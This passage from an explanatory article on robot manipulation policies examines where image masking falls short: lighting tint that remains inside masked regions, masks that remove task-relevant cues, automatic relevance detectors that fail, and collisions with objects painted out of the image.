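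However, the method can only amplify a response to the mug that the policy already has. If the policy relies entirely on the lamp, *p* and *p*′ are equal and the formula returns the original probabilities. Each decision also requires at least two runs of the policy, which take about 0.16 seconds at the speed above if they happen in sequence. Finding the object and painting it out takes additional time. Removing the wrong object would suppress something the policy should respond to.

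### Light on the marked object

A mask can remove the wall, the tablecloth and the ceiling lamp, but the mug keeps the tint of the lamp's light. The tint also remains when software pastes the mug onto a new background. Gaze maps, spoken hints and automatic object selection have the same limit, because they all mark regions of the image, and lighting also changes the pixels inside those regions.

Masking weakens the lighting signal. In the gripper example where the object affected one pixel and the light affected a hundred, lighting accounted for about 99% of the policy's response. If a mask leaves only nine of the pixels affected by light, that share falls to 90%, and if it leaves only one, the share is still 50%.

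A hard mask can even make lighting more difficult to handle. Under the evening lamp from the earlier example, a white mug might measure 117 in the blue channel. A cream mug that reflects half as much blue light would measure the same in daylight. With the grey worktop in view, a policy could tell the two apart, because the worktop looks yellowish under the lamp and grey in daylight. Once the mask blacks out everything around the mug, both cases give the same pixels, so a policy whose task depends on the mug's colour can't correct for the light.

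Marking therefore has to be combined with varied lighting on the object. A laboratory could relight the masked recordings or train the encoder on paired photographs of the marked mug under different lamps. None of the experiments with gaze, markers or automatic maps tested such a combination.

### When the mask leaves something out

In one simulated task used by Dai and colleagues, the robot has to open a drawer if a light bulb is on and move a sliding door if it is off. A general rule to ignore light would remove the information the robot needs, but the demonstrator can say aloud that this bulb matters. If the demonstrator forgets to mention it, the masked images look the same for both actions. With both actions equally common, the policy can do no better than guess. Dai and colleagues recognise that people may forget an object or name an irrelevant one, and suggest that the robot could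 prompt them.

Selecting the relevant parts automatically can fail in other ways. The detector that Gong and colleagues used could not find the robot's own gripper, so they had to train a second detector for it. Their vision-language model also labels objects as relevant or irrelevant only at the start of each stretch in which the same objects stay in view. If a pedestrian labelled irrelevant on the pavement then stepped into the road, and no new object appeared, the map would still leave that person out.

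Relevance can also depend on the robot's path. A bottle that has nothing to do with the mugs becomes relevant when it stands between the arm and the shelf. Painting it out of the image while the robot runs could cause the arm to hit it. A separate collision check on the unedited image or on depth measurements would guard against this.

A simple test for masks made before training is to show someone only the masked recordings and ask where each mug should go and what the arm must avoid. If the person can't tell, the mask has removed something the policy needs.
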